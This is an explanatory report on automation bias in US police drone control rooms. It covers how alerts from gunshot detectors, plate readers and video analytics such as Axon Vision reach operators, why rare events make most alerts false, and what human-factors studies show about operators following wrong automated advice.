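# Overreliance on AI alerts in police drone control rooms: automation bias and human oversight

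## How police drone control rooms work and what overreliance means

A police drone control room is an office from which officers and civilian staff remotely fly camera drones over a city. The drones are kept in docks, mostly on rooftops. When something seems to have happened, an operator sends one out, watches the video and tells officers on the ground what to expect. Often the first sign of an incident is an alert, a message that software puts on the operator's screen when, for example, microphones pick up a bang that resembles gunfire or a roadside camera matches a number plate to a list of stolen cars. Overreliance means depending on such automation more than its accuracy justifies. It matters here because the operator's reading of an alert can reach armed officers before any of them has seen the scene.

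American police call the arrangement "drone as first responder", or DFR. The first programme began in 2018, and DroneXL, a drone news site, credits the Chula Vista police in California with inventing the model.

### One call from start to finish

*Drone as First Responder*, a guide from CJTTEC, a technology-testing centre linked to the US Department of Justice, divides a typical flight into five stages: triage, deployment, monitoring and informing, return, and documentation. Most of the harm from overreliance can occur in the triage and monitoring stages.

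In triage, someone follows the incoming emergency calls and decides whether a drone would help, considering the weather, the distance and the type of call. Staff may also divert a drone already in the air to something more urgent. In Brookhaven, Georgia, a communications operator listens to the 911 call live and runs through a mental checklist, then asks a pilot stationed on a roof to launch. The drone often arrives within 70 seconds. Brookhaven's programme handled over 1,700 calls in 2024, and the drone arrived first on 72% of them.

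A pilot can fly a police drone from the launch site or from a distant control room, or the drone can take off and fly to the incident by itself, usually because an outside sensor such as a gunshot detector has triggered it. Once the drone is overhead, the operator uses the ordinary and thermal cameras and describes the scene to dispatchers and officers. CJTTEC gives the example of a person whom a caller reports as armed but who turns out to be holding a phone or a lighter. This example is a good argument for sending a drone, but it also shows how much depends on the operator viewing the video with an open mind, since a phone can look like a gun to someone who expects one.

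In Las Vegas on 12 May 2026, for example, a homeowner who was out of town got a warning from their security cameras that someone was trying to get in, and phoned the police. A drone left its dock and was overhead in seconds, and the response ended in an arrest, according to *LVMPD Drone Foils Las Vegas Home Break-In, Leads To Arrest* (2026), a VegasNews.com report based on the police account. In this case, the homeowner received the automated warning and decided to call the police. When a plate reader sends alerts directly to the control room, the operator may be the first person to judge whether an alert is right.

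### What the dashboard combines

The operator works at a dashboard, one or more screens that combine drone video, maps, emergency calls and alerts. Three products appear repeatedly in American programmes.

DFR Command is made by Skydio, which also makes the drones. In August 2026 Skydio counted more than 35 connected systems and over 25 million calls for service processed, up from 10 million in February. Each incident appears as a marker over its location, so the pilot does not have to copy an address from a dispatch screen. The Los Angeles police average more than 9,000 markers a day, or about one every ten seconds. Some markers are plainly alerts, from gunshot sensors, plate readers and detectors of unauthorised drones. Others come from people, such as a 911 caller or an officer who requests support through a body-worn camera. A third group falls between the two. In Winston-Salem, North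 Carolina, operators receive the live audio of a 911 call with a transcript and an AI-generated summary, so they may be reading software's version of what the caller said.

Axon Fusus is a platform for real-time crime centres, the rooms where police departments pool their live data. It shows drone video beside feeds from body-worn and vehicle cameras, CCTV and social media. Charlton, in *Skydio DFR Command + Axon Fusus Integration Now Available*, says that any alert in Fusus also appears in DFR Command as a pending call for service. An operator can then click once to send a drone to a gunshot or licence plate alert. The drone flies itself there and can be airborne within 20 seconds. This is convenient, but the marketing does not mention the drawback that a detector's output enters the same queue as a human caller's report, so an operator in a hurry has to notice which is which.

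FlockOS, from the plate-reader company Flock Safety, does a similar job on a single map. *FlockOS* lists video, plate readers, dispatch and police records, 911 calls, gunshot detection and drones among its inputs. *Flock DFR* advertises sending docked drones to the coordinates of a 911 call, a plate match or a detected gunshot. A drone sent to check one alert can produce another, because Flock's drones also read number plates, as a company executive told prospective police customers in remarks published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group.

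It is unclear whether an alert can launch a drone automatically or only prompt someone to launch it. In February 2026 Skydio described its alert connections as a way to "automatically initiate" launches. By August it described the same kind of connection as giving an authorised pilot the information needed to evaluate the event and respond. Flock Safety's *Real-Time Crime Center* page advertises "auto-launch drones". In Miami Beach, CJTTEC found police testing a feature that lets a drone take off by itself and fly to an officer who requests backup, although pilots there still flew most missions by hand. Most likely, the technology permits automatic launch and each department decides how far to use it. Most of these descriptions come from the companies that sell the products, so they are decent evidence of what the software can do but a poor guide to how operators use it.

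### Las Vegas

The Las Vegas Metropolitan Police Department runs one of the largest programmes in the country. Its control room officially opened in January 2026, on the same premises as its real-time crime centre, Fusion Watch. The department's briefing slides, *Drone as First Responder*, list 12 dock locations, 38 remotely flown drones and 16 mobile ones for field use, with coverage of about 130 square miles. Press accounts report 13 docks. Sheehan (2026), in *Inside LVMPD's Fusion Watch Center*, places ten of them at police area commands and three at fire stations.

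Two sergeants supervise sixteen pilots, six of them police officers and ten civilians. They cover all seven days in two overlapping ten-hour shifts, from 7 a.m. to 5 p.m. and from 2.30 p.m. to 12.30 a.m. The crime centre runs around the clock, and KTNV's *Las Vegas police expand drone program with new operation center* reports that the department plans to run the drones around the clock too. One pilot can summon a second drone to relieve one that is low on battery, which is a first step towards one person handling several aircraft.

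The department deployed drones 345 times in May 2025 and 2,270 times in April 2026, according to The Nevada Independent's *Vegas police are filling the sky with camera-equipped drones*. The April 2026 figure is about 76 deployments a day. The slides list 10,564 flights and 2,496 flight hours for 2025, an average of about 14 minutes a flight. According to the slides, drones reach the scene before patrol units nearly 70% of the time.

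Alerts reach this room in several ways. When the ShotSpotter gunshot-detection system reports a shooting, a marker automatically appears on the pilots' dashboard. Horwath's *Photos*, a Las Vegas Review-Journal report on the January opening, describes rows of staff facing "a sea of screens" as an alarm much like a mobile phone's signaled that a plate reader had found a stolen vehicle. Sheehan heard an alert on her own visit and watched staff review it and decide whether to follow up. The department publishes the times and paths of its flights, but a count of the alerts that staff reviewed and rejected would be more useful for judging overreliance.

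### How many agencies

A US police department needs a waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to fly a drone beyond the pilot's line of sight, and the FAA made the process much quicker in April 2025. Records that EFF published in July 2026 list over 1,000 public safety agencies, including fire and emergency services, that obtained the new waiver by February 2026. The FAA had granted 976 DFR waivers in the seven years before the change. These figures should not be added together, because the first counts agencies and the second counts waivers. Many departments may also appear in both, since the new waiver replaces older approvals under the FAA's *Part 91 Public Aircraft/Public Safety Operations Certificate of Waiver and Authorization* (2025).

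A waiver also only gives permission, so an agency that holds one may not be running a programme. CJTTEC, writing after the rule change, estimated that about 1,700 agencies used drones in some way and that only several dozen had a DFR programme. That number is surely higher by now. AH Datalytics' *Law Enforcement Drone Flight Log*, which collects logs that agencies choose to publish, listed 294,652 flights from 182 agencies on 3 September 2026, though it covers police drones generally. New programmes keep starting. FireRescue1's *Ariz. city launches 'Drone as First Responder' program for emergency calls* (2026) reported on 2 December that Tucson's police and fire departments had launched one and expected drones to reach the scene in two to three minutes.

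Comparable figures from outside the United States are older and less specific. In response to freedom-of-information requests in 2020, at least 40 UK police forces reported using a total of at least 288 drones. Those figures include all types of police drones, regardless of how they were launched.

### The vocabulary of overreliance

Overreliance covers two habits, automation bias and automation complacency. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output instead of checking for oneself, and to discount evidence against it. Automation complacency is checking an automated system less than its error rate warrants. Suppose a plate reader flags a stolen white saloon, but the drone's camera shows a silver hatchback there. An operator who still tells officers that the stolen car is there shows automation bias. An operator is complacent if they stop comparing the plate in the alert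 with the plate on the car because the last fifty matched, even on a day when every alert is right.

Overreliance leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a wrong alert, as when officers stop the driver of the silver hatchback. An omission error is missing an event because the software gave no alert. For example, an operator who is used to the software flagging trouble does not see a fight break out at the edge of the picture.

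Compliance means acting when an alert sounds, for example by launching a drone to a gunshot marker. Reliance, in this narrow sense, means assuming all is well when no alert sounds, for example by leaving a quiet feed unwatched. Both terms describe behaviour, whether or not it leads to a mistake, and a good deal of both is reasonable when the detector is accurate. Too much compliance produces commission errors and too much reliance produces omission errors, and the same operator can be prone to one and not the other.

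The classic evidence of automation bias comes from a 1992 aviation experiment by Mosier and colleagues, described in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026). Pilots dealt with a simulated engine fire, and an automated checklist wrongly advised those using it to shut down the engine that was not burning. Of these pilots, 75% complied, although the cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. With a traditional checklist, 25% made the same error. The result applies only partly to drones, because the checklist recommended a specific action, and later research suggests that bias is stronger with such recommendations than with aids that help people analyse a situation. A gunshot marker on a map only shows a location, though one with a one-click launch button is closer to the checklist.

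Jovchevski and colleagues add that an error counts as automation bias only if contrary evidence was available. A pilot who launches at a gunshot marker usually has nothing else to go on, so flying to what proves to be a firework is a commission error but not automation bias. Bias becomes possible once the video arrives, and Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish a weak form from a strong one. An operator who never zooms in on a number plate to check an alert shows the weak form, while one who reads the plate, sees that it doesn't match and follows the alert anyway shows the strong form. They also suggest that errors made under an unreasonable workload may not count as automation bias at all, which shifts attention from the operator to whoever set the workload.

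### Approving and monitoring

Operators can supervise the software in two ways. In an arrangement engineers call "human in the loop", the pilot evaluates each marker and clicks to approve any action. If the pilot does nothing, the drone stays in its dock. In a "human on the loop" arrangement, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in, so a moment's inattention can let a mistaken flight continue.

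Having an operator approve each launch is often safer than having them only monitor the drone, but a click is weak evidence that they used judgement. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that automation bias erodes a user's meaningful control over an AI system. This applies to an operator who approves every launch by reflex. One operator may also do both jobs within a few minutes, approving a launch and then monitoring a drone that flies itself.

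### Where the evidence comes from

No published study appears to have measured automation bias in police drone operators. The closest work covers other tasks or settings. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors*, tested how the kind of error an automated aid makes affects the people using it, but their task was avoiding collisions in a drone simulation. Stone, Schnieders and colleagues, in *Human-Robot Interaction with Drones and Drone Swarms in Law Enforcement Clearing Operations*, studied a police task, searching a building for threats with the help of drones. They looked at trust, situational awareness and mental demand, but not in a control room receiving alerts from across a city.

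Most of what researchers know about overreliance therefore comes from studies of pilots in simulators, military simulations, CCTV monitoring and face matching, and from the record of what police have done with other automated alerts. The same basic habits appear in so many of these settings that drone operators probably share them. But an error rate measured in a cockpit simulator cannot be used to estimate how often a civilian drone pilot errs in the ninth hour of a shift in Las Vegas.

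## How an alert is produced and how often it is wrong

An operator can reasonably trust alerts that are nearly always right, so judging overreliance requires knowing how often the alerts are right. That rate is easy to overestimate. The events police want to find are so rare that software that makes a mistake on only one video clip in a hundred can still send mostly false alerts.

### From the camera to the screen

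A camera overlooking a car park might, for example, send video to software set up to report fights. The software divides the video into short clips. A detection model, a program trained on many labelled examples of fights and ordinary scenes, gives each clip a score, usually between 0 and 1, for how closely it resembles the fights. If the score is above a threshold, the software issues an alert. Routing rules then determine whose screen shows the alert and what comes with it, such as a location, a still picture or the live video.

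Police products often add steps. Axon (2025), in a product sheet for its Fusus platform, describes software that first detects an object, such as a person, vehicle or bag, and then classifies it. It classifies people by features including gender, clothing colour, and whether they are wearing a hat or backpack. Staff can then set rules for alerts, for example when someone enters a closed area, or when a person with a white top, blue trousers and a bag appears on any camera in a chosen district.

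Each step can add errors. Suppose the software classifies each of those three features correctly 90% of the time, and that the mistakes are independent. It will then get all three right for only 73% of the people who fit the description, so a rule that requires all three will miss more than a quarter of them. A correct match can also be the wrong person. If one passer-by in 200 is dressed that way and 20,000 people walk past the cameras in a day, even perfect software will find 100 matches, and at most one of them is the suspect. All 100 match the description, but an officer who stopped them all would stop at least 99 wrong people. An accuracy figure for such a product therefore means little unless one knows whether it measures how often the software matches the description correctly or how often it finds the suspect.

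### Hits, misses and false alerts

If the software issues an alert for a clip of a real event, such as a fight, the alert is a hit. If it issues none, that is a miss. An alert for an uneventful clip is a false alert. The hit rate, H, is the share of real events that produce an alert, and the false-alert rate, F, is the share of uneventful clips that produce one. People often confuse F with the share of alerts that are false, which is usually far larger.

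Lowering the alert threshold catches more fights but also produces more false alerts. No threshold can separate every fight from every harmless scene, because the model may score two friends wrestling on the grass higher than a real fight half hidden behind a van. To reduce both missed fights and false alerts, an agency needs a better model or better images.

What the operator most needs to know is precision, the share of alerts that are correct. It depends on H, on F and on the base rate p, which is the share of clips that contain a real event:

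precision = pH / (pH + (1 − p)F)

The numerator, pH, is the share of all clips that show a real event and produce an alert. The denominator adds (1 − p)F, the share that are uneventful but also produce an alert. When p is tiny, 1 − p is almost 1, so false alerts can far outnumber true ones even if F is small.

### A worked example

This example uses invented figures to show the trade-off. Software examines 10,000 clips during a shift, and ten of them contain a real event, a base rate of 0.1%. The agency can choose a lenient threshold, with H at 90% and F at 1%, or a strict one, with H at 70% and F at 0.1%. An operator needs 30 seconds to check each alert.

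| | Lenient threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Real events that produce an alert | 9 | 7 |
| Real events missed | 1 | 3 |
| False alerts | about 100 | about 10 |
| Precision | about 8% | about 41% |
| Time spent checking | about 55 minutes | about 8½ minutes |

With the lenient threshold, about eleven alerts in twelve are wrong. The strict threshold saves 46 minutes of checking but misses two more events, so the operator spends 23 minutes of checking for each extra event the lenient threshold catches. That seems worthwhile if the event is a person lying unconscious, but not if it is somebody cutting across a closed car park. A separate threshold for each type of event would therefore make sense. The calculation leaves out how a long run of false alerts affects the operator's willingness to check the next one, which may matter more than the time spent checking.

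Overall accuracy is a poor guide here. The lenient setting classifies 99% of the clips correctly, but software that never issued an alert would be useless and still classify 99.9% correctly, or about 9,990 clips out of 10,000.

When events are rare, precision depends much more on the false-alert rate than on the hit rate. With F at 1%, raising H from 90% to 100% would increase precision from about 8% to about 9%. Cutting F to 0.1% and leaving H at 90% would increase it to about 47%. An alert in this example is more likely to be right than wrong only if the software produces fewer than about one false alert per 1,100 uneventful clips.

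### Base rates in the control room

If a clip lasts ten seconds, three cameras produce more than ten thousand clips in a ten-hour shift. Axon (2026) describes its customers' environments as having hundreds or thousands of cameras, and 300 cameras would produce 1.08 million clips in the same shift. Even the strict setting would then generate over 1,000 false alerts, which would take nine hours to check. Software can reduce that number by merging repeated alerts about the same scene, but an agency that wanted no more than 20 false alerts a shift would still need a false-alert rate of about one in 54,000 clips. A network of that size probably has to use very strict thresholds and accept that it will miss some real events.

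Base rates also differ between cameras. A fixed camera mostly records people walking past, while a drone sent to an emergency call films a place where somebody has already reported trouble. If one clip in 20 from that drone showed a real event, the lenient setting would have a precision of about 83%, against 8% for the fixed cameras, with no change to the software. An operator who learned to trust alerts from drones at emergency calls would be badly misled by the same alerts from a street camera, and one used to the street camera might dismiss a correct alert from the drone.

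Another Axon product shows the same effect. In October 2026, Axon (2026) introduced Guardian, a set of features that includes a detector for conflicts between officers and the public, alongside its Body 5 camera. Guardian analyses video from an officer's body-worn camera and sends an alert to Fusus, where a person watches the livestream and decides whether the officer needs help. It works only while the camera is recording. Officers tend to record when they are dealing with someone, so conflict should be more common in that video than in street camera footage, and the alerts should be more precise. Axon had not yet given a date for general release.

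The base rate can also make test results misleading. Researchers often test a detector on clips in which the event is common, because they need enough examples to measure the hit rate. If half the test clips contained a fight, the lenient detector would have a precision of almost 99%. A company could honestly publish that figure, but in a department that bought the product, only 8% of alerts would be right.

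A department can calculate precision if operators record what each alert turned out to be. It cannot get the hit rate from the same records, because they don't include missed events. With the lenient threshold, 9,891 clips produce no alert and one of them contains a real event. Someone would have to watch more than 27 hours of video to find it. Staging fights and falls in front of the cameras is a quicker way to estimate the hit rate, although actors in good light are probably easier to detect than real incidents. Because false alerts annoy people every day and misses mostly go unnoticed, complaints from the control room are likely to push thresholds upwards.

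### Detection from the air

Drone video is harder to analyse than video from a wall-mounted camera, mainly because the people in it appear so small. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) sorts objects by the number of pixels they cover. Anything under 1,024 pixels (32 by 32) counts as small, and anything under 64 pixels (8 by 8) falls in the smallest class. The 64-pixel limit is based on how YOLO, a widely used family of detection models, divides the picture into a grid. The cells of its finest grid are 8 pixels across, so an object in the smallest class covers less area than a single cell.

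To estimate roughly how large a person appears, suppose a drone hovers at 60 metres with its camera pointing straight down, and the picture shows an area 100 metres wide. In 4K video, which is 3,840 pixels wide, a standing person's head and shoulders cover about 220 pixels. In a thermal picture 640 pixels wide, they cover about six. Many systems also shrink the picture before analysing it, to save computing time. If the 4K picture were shrunk to a third of its width and height, the person would cover about 25 pixels.

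The operator can zoom in. If the thermal picture covered 20 metres of ground instead of 100, the person would fill about 150 pixels, which is still small but much more workable. But the picture would show only a twenty-fifth of the area, and the software cannot detect anything outside the picture.

Thermal cameras are the usual choice in darkness because they record heat and need no light. However, locating a target in thermal video remains difficult when the target is small or hard to distinguish from its background (*What Frame-Level Labels Can and Cannot Do for Small-UAV Point Detection*, 2026). A person stands out well on a cold field, but on a summer evening in Las Vegas the pavement may be about as warm as the person walking on it.

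Both papers study thermal cameras that look for drones, and neither tested video of people filmed from a drone. Small targets are a problem in police footage too, because six pixels hold little information about any object. The papers' accuracy scores can't be applied to police footage, because a small aircraft and a person in a crowd differ in shape, movement and background. Judging a police product would require its hit rate for each type of event and its number of false alerts per hour, measured over ordinary streets by day and by night.

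Camera angle and movement also cause problems. Pictures taken from walls and lamp posts mostly show people from the side, with legs and a face, so a model trained on them has had little training on the view from directly above, which shows mainly the head and shoulders. Someone who collapses looks shorter from a wall camera but larger from overhead, so a model that associates a fall with a drop in height may fail. Several of the rules in Axon's 2025 product sheet, such as an alert when someone crosses a line, are simple to apply when the camera stays still. When a drone moves, the whole picture shifts, and the software must continually work out where the camera is pointing to keep a line drawn along a kerb in place.

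### Axon Vision

Axon Vision is the clearest recent example of a system that produces alerts from live video. Axon introduced it in April 2026 at Axon Week, its annual user conference (SecurityInfoWatch, *Axon Expands AI Capabilities to Enhance Real-Time Public Safety Response*, 2026). Vision analyses camera feeds inside Fusus and puts alerts on the operator's map next to the live video. According to Axon's *See what matters sooner*, the events it detects include fights, fires, unresponsive people, unauthorised entry and vehicle collisions. The agency chooses which cameras to include, which activities to detect and where the alerts go. Vision does not identify faces or predict what anyone will do.

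Axon's *Rethinking vision* (2026) requires every detector to rest on conditions that people can observe and test, such as the number of people in a place, a fall or a breached perimeter. Axon promises not to ship a detector that it cannot clearly define and validate. This is a sensible rule, because nobody can measure a hit rate without first agreeing on what counts as an event. Some of the proposed uses fit this rule better than others. Two people who watch the same clip will nearly always agree on whether someone fell over, but they could easily disagree about the early signs of "escalating conflict" that Axon suggests Vision could help prison staff notice.

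Axon describes three human checks. When the system is less certain about a detection, trained reviewers look at it before the operational team gets an alert. Higher-impact alerts need human review and a supervisor's sign-off, with a record of who approved what. A person must also review every alert before anyone acts on it. Whether a second reviewer catches what the first one missed depends heavily on how the agency arranges the reviewers' work.

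Axon has published little about how well Vision performs. In its 2026 overview, the company said it was still developing performance benchmarks with its ethics council. It lets the models adapt to each agency's own video and does not use one agency's data to tune another's model. That is good for privacy, but it means that a precision figure from one city may not hold in another.

It is unclear whether Vision has reached general release. In April, Axon planned field trials for mid-2026 and general availability early in the fourth quarter. It intended to start with businesses and other lower-risk settings, after tests in shops and companies by Groundlight, an imaging firm that has since joined Axon. The Body 5 announcement on 24 October covers Axon's new AI features for real-time operations but does not mention Vision. Axon's product pages describe Vision in the present tense, but companies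 often describe products that are still in trials this way.

Axon has not clearly said that Vision analyses drone video either. It describes Vision as working across "connected camera feeds" and lists drone feeds as a separate part of Fusus. Connecting the two would probably not be hard, since Fusus already shows live drone video, and Axon has a growing commercial reason to do it. SecurityInfoWatch's *Axon to Invest $1.2B in Skydio, Gain Exclusive Public Safety Distribution Rights* (2026) reported in November that Axon would become Skydio's only distributor to public safety agencies in the United States and Canada. But a model that works well on fixed cameras would need new testing on drone video because of the issues with size, angle and movement described above.

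### Errors with high confidence

Sending uncertain detections to reviewers first is a reasonable use of people's time, but it doesn't catch mistakes that have a high confidence score. Axon doesn't describe a first review for confident detections, so these presumably go straight to the operator.

The lenient setting from the worked example produces about 109 alerts, of which 9 are correct. If 7 of the 9 correct alerts and 20 of the 100 false ones have high scores, the other 82 go to the reviewers. Perfect reviewers would discard the 80 false alerts and pass on the 2 correct ones. The operator would then receive 29 alerts, 9 of them correct. Precision would rise from 8% to 31%, and the operator would spend 40 fewer minutes checking alerts.

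However, all 20 remaining errors are among the 27 high-scoring alerts that skipped review, so only 7 of those alerts, about 26%, are right. Both alerts that the software scored as doubtful are right, because a reviewer has already checked them. In this example, low-scoring alerts are more reliable than high-scoring ones, the opposite of what most operators would assume. Real reviewers make mistakes, and a much larger share of real high-scoring alerts may be right, but the pattern will appear to some extent wherever reviewers see only the uncertain cases.

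Axon says Vision shows its level of confidence to the person who decides. That is useful only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that alerts marked 95% are right about 95% of the time. Engineers can calibrate scores on a test collection, but if events are much more common in the collection than on the street, the scores will be too high in real use. A department could check this by grouping its past alerts by score and calculating what share of each group was correct.

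Some confident errors are easy for an operator to catch. The software classifies a fight staged by a film crew as a real one, but the crew's lights and cameras are obvious to a person. Other errors are harder to catch, because a man asleep on a bench may look exactly like an unconscious one, and an operator who zooms in sees the same still figure that produced the high score. Watching for longer may help, but often somebody has to go and speak to him.

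An alert can also bypass both extra checks. The first applies when the system is uncertain, and the second, a supervisor's sign-off, applies when the consequences could be serious. If the system is confident and the agency has classed the alert as routine, one operator is the only safeguard, even if that classification is wrong. For example, an alert for unauthorised entry may seem routine, but it can lead the operator to send a drone and officers to arrive expecting a burglar.

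### Events outside the list

A detector can report only the types of event it was built or configured to find. If an agency has chosen fights, fires and unauthorised entry, the software has no category for a child wandering towards a busy road, even if the child is clearly visible. It produces no score for that event to compare with a threshold, and lowering the threshold for fights would not help. A dashboard with no alerts therefore means only that nothing scored high enough in the categories the agency chose.

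Newer systems use general models that can describe almost anything in a picture, but experiments suggest they may still fail to mention the child if they are told to look for something else. In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) wrote 64 radiology scenarios, each with a lung nodule and a second, life-threatening finding such as a collapsed lung under pressure. Four language models from OpenAI and Anthropic mentioned the second finding almost every time when told to report everything significant, in between 8% and 53% of cases when told to work up the nodule in detail, and never when told to report only the nodule.

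The last result follows the instruction. The middle one is more worrying, because a model asked for a detailed report on one thing is still free to mention another, and a doctor would want to know. Shin found a similar effect with pictures. He placed a star or a faint disc on chest images and asked four models to count the pairs of ribs. Two never mentioned the star, and the other two mentioned it about half the time. When he asked them to describe everything, the models reported the star in 79% to 96% of cases.

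None of this was surveillance video, and other AI models judged whether each answer had mentioned the finding. The effect was also weaker in a set of driving scenarios with more conspicuous hazards, and one leading model was largely unaffected. The percentages therefore can't reliably predict how often a police system would overlook a child near a road. The results do show that a model able to describe a danger may still not report it when its instructions concern something else.

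In a smaller test of 24 scenarios, a separate AI process with an open-ended instruction recovered every finding that the first had left out. An agency could try the same with video by running a general check alongside the specific detectors. But busy streets are full of unusual but harmless things, so the general check would need its own threshold. A low threshold could bring back the many false alerts that a narrow list of events helps to prevent.

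## How operators decide whether to trust an alert

An operator looking at a new alert seldom knows how often alerts like it are correct. They have to judge it from their memory of earlier alerts, their opinion of the software and what the video shows. Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied people in this position using cockpit gauges, drone simulators and pairs of faces. They have found fairly consistently that people follow a good deal of wrong advice from automated aids, even when they could easily check it, and also reject a good deal of correct advice. Most participants were students or members of the public, not police operators.

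### When a good aid is wrong

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had people do a simulated flight task. Some of them had a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. People without the computer did better than people whose computer was very reliable but not perfect. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives detailed figures from what appears to be the same experiment.

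Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while also watching a map and four gauges. Over the eight flights, 100 events required them to press a button, for example when a gauge entered its red zone. Half of the students had a monitoring aid that displayed messages about these events and recommended responses. The aid gave no message for six of the events and a wrong recommendation for another six. The experimenters told these students that the aid might be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

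Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41%) of the six events that came without a message, while students with no aid missed 0.18 (3%). The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 (65%) of the six wrong recommendations, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. They could have seen that a recommendation was wrong just by looking at the gauges or the map.

The 3% figure probably makes the unaided students look more accurate than they were. Any button press, even the wrong one, counted as noticing one of the six events, and the same students responded correctly to only 82% of the ordinary events. But both groups were scored the same way, so the scoring can't explain a gap this large.

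Students with the aid still did better overall, averaging about 89 correct responses over all 100 events, compared with about 84 for those without it. This was because the aid helped on the 88 events it handled properly. The finding that people did better without the aid applies only to the events on which it failed.

The students underestimated the aid, guessing on average that it was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. An operator could likewise sincerely tell a supervisor that the alerts are unreliable and still act on most of them. Asking staff how much they trust a system is therefore a poor way to find out how they use it.

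A drone operator similarly divides attention between flying, watching and talking to officers, but usually has a worse way to check an alert. The students had gauges that were never wrong, while the operator may have only a small, blurred figure in a thermal image.

### Attention and experience

In an influential explanation of such errors, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) argue that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both. A person with several tasks cannot watch everything, so they give less attention to whatever the automation seems to be handling. Usually nothing bad happens, which makes the next check seem less worthwhile. When the automation fails, the person may not be looking at the information that would reveal the failure, or may look at it without taking it in. This is how someone can glance at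 a gauge and still follow a recommendation that the gauge contradicts.

This account explains why complacency appears mainly when tasks compete for attention. It also makes complacency look much less like laziness, because an operator who stops comparing plates after fifty correct matches gains time for other work, which is a sensible choice on most days.

Experience does not prevent complacency or automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey found both in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not cure complacency and that training and instructions do not prevent bias. Experts are better at reading the raw information, but they have no more attention to divide and have often seen the automation be right thousands of times. Mosier and colleagues found that more experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors, in which they missed problems the automation had not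 flagged. In radiology, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) found that wrong AI suggestions made mammogram readers less accurate at every level of experience, although less experienced readers followed the suggestions more often. A long police career may well help an operator recognise a fight, but there is no good reason to assume it makes them check alerts more carefully.

Alberdi et al. (2009) object to the word "over-reliance". They argue that it can misrepresent why people miss things when using alerting systems, and that it encourages managers to respond with training when the cause lies elsewhere. They have a point, because an operator whose full attention is on an alert on one feed can miss a fight at the edge of another. The operator might have missed the fight even with no trust in the software, although the error looks like relying on it to flag trouble. Counting such errors as overreliance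 is reasonable only if the operator would have looked had they trusted the software less.

### False alerts and misses

The psychologist Meyer separated compliance from reliance and treated them as responses to different kinds of error. False alerts should reduce compliance, so people hesitate when an alert sounds, while missed events should reduce reliance, so people keep checking for themselves when no alert sounds.

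Dixon and Wickens tested how alarm errors affect pilots in two experiments with a simulated drone. Pilots flew a route, searched the ground for targets and watched gauges for system failures, which an alarm was supposed to signal. They did worse at their other tasks when the alarm missed more failures, and responded more slowly to real failures when it gave more false alerts.

In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) repeated part of this work with an eye tracker. They divided 39 student pilots into four groups. One group had no alarm and one had a perfect alarm. The other two had alarms that were 60% reliable, one producing mostly false alerts and the other mostly misses. The pilots knew which kind of error to expect.

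| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | Mostly false alerts | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures detected when busy | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Average time to respond when busy | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |
| Time before first look at the gauges when busy | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4 s |
| Share of gaze on the gauges in quiet periods | 13% | 6% | 11% | 19% |
| Ground targets found in quiet periods | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |

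Pilots whose alarm mostly missed failures looked at the gauges within four seconds when it did sound, as quickly as those with a perfect alarm. Between alerts, they spent three times as much of their time looking at the gauges, and they seem to have found fewer ground targets as a result, although the difference could be due to chance. Pilots who got mostly false alerts took 16 seconds to look, hardly faster than those with no alarm. They then spent about seven seconds longer than the perfect-alarm group checking that the alert was real, and they detected fewer than half of the failures when busy.

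In quiet periods every group detected every failure, so the harm appeared only when pilots had too much to do. Each group had only about ten pilots, and each pilot faced ten failures, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The participants' work in this experiment looks the most like a police operator's, but the alerts concerned the drone's own systems. A pilot can quickly tell from a gauge whether a system has failed, but an operator watching video of two men shoving each other needs longer to tell whether a fight has started.

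In a more sensitive test, false alerts reduced both compliance and reliance, contrary to Meyer's division between the two. For *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) had 32 students do a joystick task while monitoring a gauge that required mental arithmetic. A failure occurred in 40 of the 80 trials. For one group, the aid flagged every failure but also gave 32 false alerts. Because the aid never missed a failure, these students could safely have ignored the gauge until the aid sounded. But even when there was no alert, their joystick control was worse than that of students with a perfect aid, which suggests that they kept checking the gauge instead of relying on the aid's silence.

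Misses reduced only students' reliance on the aid, that is, their trust that silence meant no failure. After a correct alert, students whose aid missed most failures responded in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as those with a perfect aid. Students whose aid often gave false alerts took 1.69 seconds, longer than the 0.91 seconds that students without an aid needed to notice the same failures.

Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alerts may damage trust more widely than misses because a false alert is immediately obvious and annoying, while a miss may go unnoticed. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, a study of imperfect cockpit alerts, also identifies the obviousness of errors as a factor that can change how much people depend on automation. Another possibility is that frequent alerts simply interrupted the students' other work.

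This is an argument for departments to set a stricter alert threshold than a simple count of hits and minutes would suggest. A lenient threshold catches more events but may slow the response to all of them. It is hard to predict the size of that delay from these students, because about 56% of their alerts were correct, which is likely far higher than the rate for many surveillance detectors. The screen also flashed green or red at the end of every trial to show them whether they had been right, whereas a police operator who dismisses an alert may never find out.

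### The 70% crossover

People follow some of a bad aid's wrong advice and spend time checking the rest, although in theory they could ignore it and do no worse than without it. Wickens and Dixon (2007) put the break-even point at about 70% reliability, below which people with an aid did worse than people without one. Their synthesis drew on 20 studies, although a later review counted only 16 that met its criteria.

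Skitka's figures show how this can happen. For each event the aid handled properly, students who had it gave about 0.13 more correct responses than students without it, but for each event it got wrong they gave about 0.52 fewer, a difference four times as large. If students behaved the same way however accurate the aid was, it would have improved their performance on this task only when it was right on more than 80% of events, though they would probably have been more careful with a worse aid.

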